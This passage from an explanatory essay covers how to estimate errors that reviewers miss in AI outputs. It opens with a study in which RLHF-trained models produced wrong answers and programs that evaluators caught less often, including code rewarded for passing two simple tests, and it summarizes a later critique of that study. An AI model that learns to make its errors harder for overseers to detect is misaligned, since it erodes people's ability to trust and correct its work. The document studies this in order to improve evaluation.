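In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The labels came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem (34 on average). Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

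Wen and colleagues report how often evaluators accepted a wrong output. The table instead gives the share of wrong outputs they did not accept, including those they were unsure about.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgments of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading | People's general preferences between chatbot answers | 53.3% | 29.8% |
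| Programming | Two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the drop. Less effort can't explain it either, at least in programming, where the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540). The model's accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, even though people approved its outputs more often.

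The training reward for programming suggests how the errors became subtler. In a pilot study, people had judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. One such program passed only 26.8% of the problem's official tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

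Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reran part of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found problems with the training. The software had cut the reading passages so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the text.

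They reproduced the original pattern for the model trained on general preferences, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, gave the full passages to it and the reward model, and had the newer model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the passages for the model and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

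In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defends both choices, neither of which their own paper mentions. They write that common training software shortens long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people. Their results cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more misleading, but not on the finding that evaluators caught fewer errors in these particular outputs. They also didn't retrain the programming model, though about a third of its problem descriptions had also been cut short. The researchers would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

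### Estimating how many errors nobody found

All these detection rates leave out errors that are missing from the labels. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in an area, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The larger the share of marked animals in the second batch, the smaller the population is likely to be.

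The mathematician George Pólya applied the same reasoning to proofreaders, as Klazar explains in *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025). Suppose two checkers find 60 and 50 errors, with 40 in common. Their overlap leads to an estimate of the total, as it did for First Proof's referees. If there are e errors and the checkers independently find shares p and q of them, then

a ≈ pe, b ≈ qe, c ≈ pqe, and therefore e ≈ ab / c,

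where a and b are the numbers each checker finds and c is the number they have in common. Here 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Together the checkers found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so about five are still missing.

Klazar proves that when proofreaders work independently and each is equally likely to notice any error, the estimate usually gets closer to the true total, in percentage terms, as the number of errors grows. With few errors it can be far off, and if the proofreaders find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, found in simulations that Chapman's correction worked best for deciding whether to inspect a document again. The correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 61 × 51 / 41 − 1 = 74.9 in this example.

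Neither formula accounts for errors that both checkers are unable to notice. If the outputs contain another 30 such errors, the counts are still 60, 50 and 40, so the estimate is still 75. The true total is now 105, and the checkers have missed 35 errors instead of five.

The estimate is also too low if both checkers find the same errors difficult. Take two people like the reviewer in the first example, who each catch 80% of 60 plain errors and 10% of 40 subtle ones. They work separately, and whether one catches a given error doesn't affect whether the other does. On average, each finds 52 errors, and they have 0.8² × 60 + 0.1² × 40 = 38.8 in common. The formula gives 52 × 52 / 38.8, or about 70 errors, when there are 100. The pair has found about 65, so researchers would expect about five more when about 35 remain.

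Communication between the checkers has a similar effect. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes this in registers of deaths at work. If the police and labour inspectors know about a death, the physician who examines the body has probably heard about it too. The sources then overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. If the checkers instead divide the work between them, they overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

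### More checkers, and a test with known errors

Researchers can allow for differences in difficulty if they have more checkers. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared several methods on real inspections of software requirements. They recommend the jackknife, which allows some errors to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k checkers, it estimates the total as

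errors found + (k − 1) / k × errors that only one checker found.

An error that only one reviewer noticed could easily have been missed by everyone, so a large number of such errors suggests that others remain unfound. Four reviewers like the one in the example would together find about 74 of the 100 errors, including 13 that only one of them noticed. The estimate of the total is then 74 + 0.75 × 13, or about 84, which is better than 70 but still too low. Briand and colleagues also found that the methods tended to underestimate the total, and that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

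Planted errors can test capture-recapture estimates, because researchers know how many they planted. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models look for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Together, two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, or about 64. Of the errors that at least one of two such reviews found, both found 52.2% on average. If these averages describe the same pairs, each review found about 49 errors, and they had about 33 in common. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of at most about 71 errors, less than half of the 150 planted.

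One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors. Two different models may therefore miss fewer errors, though Song can't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a more capable one. The same-model results are also less reliable, because Song no longer had the original outputs and had to use transcribed records. Planted errors can reveal a shared blind spot this way, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

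### Inferring accuracy from verdicts alone

Capture-recapture assumes that someone has confirmed every reported error. Other statistical methods start from unconfirmed verdicts and estimate both the correct labels and the reviewers' accuracy. Dawid and Skene published one of the best known in 1979. Their method starts with provisional labels, such as those from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each reviewer misses errors or raises false alarms. It then recalculates how likely each output is to contain an error, giving more weight to more accurate reviewers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

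This can overturn a majority. Suppose 20% of outputs contain an error. Reviewer A catches 80% of errors and has a false alarm rate of 5%, while B and C each catch 30% and have a false alarm rate of 10%. If A reports an error and the other two don't, the odds that the output contains one are

0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.05 × (0.7 / 0.9)² ≈ 2.4,

which is a probability of about 71%. The majority would have labeled the output correct.

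Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can estimate the accuracy of two medical tests without knowing which patients are ill, if they apply both tests to two groups of patients. The same reasoning works for two reviewers and two sets of outputs. In one set, the reviewers' verdicts can combine in four ways, which gives three independent proportions because the four must add up to 100%. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence of errors, two detection rates and two false alarm rates. A second set supplies three more proportions and adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are now six proportions for six unknowns. The prevalence has to differ between the sets, while each reviewer's accuracy has to be the same in both. If the second set comes from a newer model with subtler errors, the reviewers' detection rates will differ, and the method can give the wrong answer.

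Both methods also assume that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another, both on outputs that are truly correct and on those that are truly faulty. Shared mistakes break this assumption, as they do for panels of AI judges. Suppose 1,000 outputs include 60 with a plain error and 40 with a subtle one. Three reviewers each catch 80% of the plain errors independently, miss every subtle one and raise no false alarms. Their verdicts would look the same if only the 60 outputs with plain errors were faulty and each reviewer had an 80% detection rate. Dawid and Skene's method would therefore label the 40 outputs with subtle errors as correct and report a detection rate of 80%, when the true rate is 48%. Reviewing more outputs would narrow the margin of error around the 80% estimate without correcting it.

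### When people verify only what somebody flagged

The remaining way to find such errors is to check outputs that nobody suspects. Many studies don't do this, including those that adjudicated only suspected medical passages or reviewed only the SWE-bench Pro tasks flagged by a filter. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports the same limit in its search for relevant research papers. People could confirm a paper's relevance only if at least one of four screening procedures had selected it. The study confirmed 316 relevant papers but couldn't count any that all four procedures had missed.

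Checking a few unflagged outputs isn't enough if researchers then simply pool the results with those for flagged outputs. Suppose a reviewer flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. Specialists check all 100 and find errors in 80. They also check a random 90 of the 900 unflagged outputs and find errors in three.

| | Checked outputs only | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with an error | 80 | 80 |
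| Flagged, without an error | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, with an error | 3 | 30 |
| Not flagged, without an error | 87 | 870 |
| Detection rate | 96% | 73% |
| False alarm rate | 19% | 2% |

Counting only the checked outputs makes the reviewer look much better at finding errors and much worse at avoiding false alarms, a distortion statisticians call verification bias. In 1983, Begg and Greenes described a correction that weights each checked item more heavily the less likely it was to be checked. Here, each of the 90 unflagged outputs that were checked counts as ten, which gives the figures in the right-hand column.

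The correction assumes that, among outputs with the same verdict, those with errors were as likely to be checked as those without. If the specialists had picked the 90 unflagged outputs that looked most suspicious, multiplying by ten would probably overestimate the number of errors. The specialists must also recognise the errors in the outputs they check, since missing an error in one of those 90 lowers the estimate by ten.

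Even with a random sample and perfect specialists, the corrected figure is imprecise. Finding three errors in 90 outputs is compatible with about 6 to 85 errors among the 900, so the reviewer's detection rate could be anywhere from 49% to 93%.
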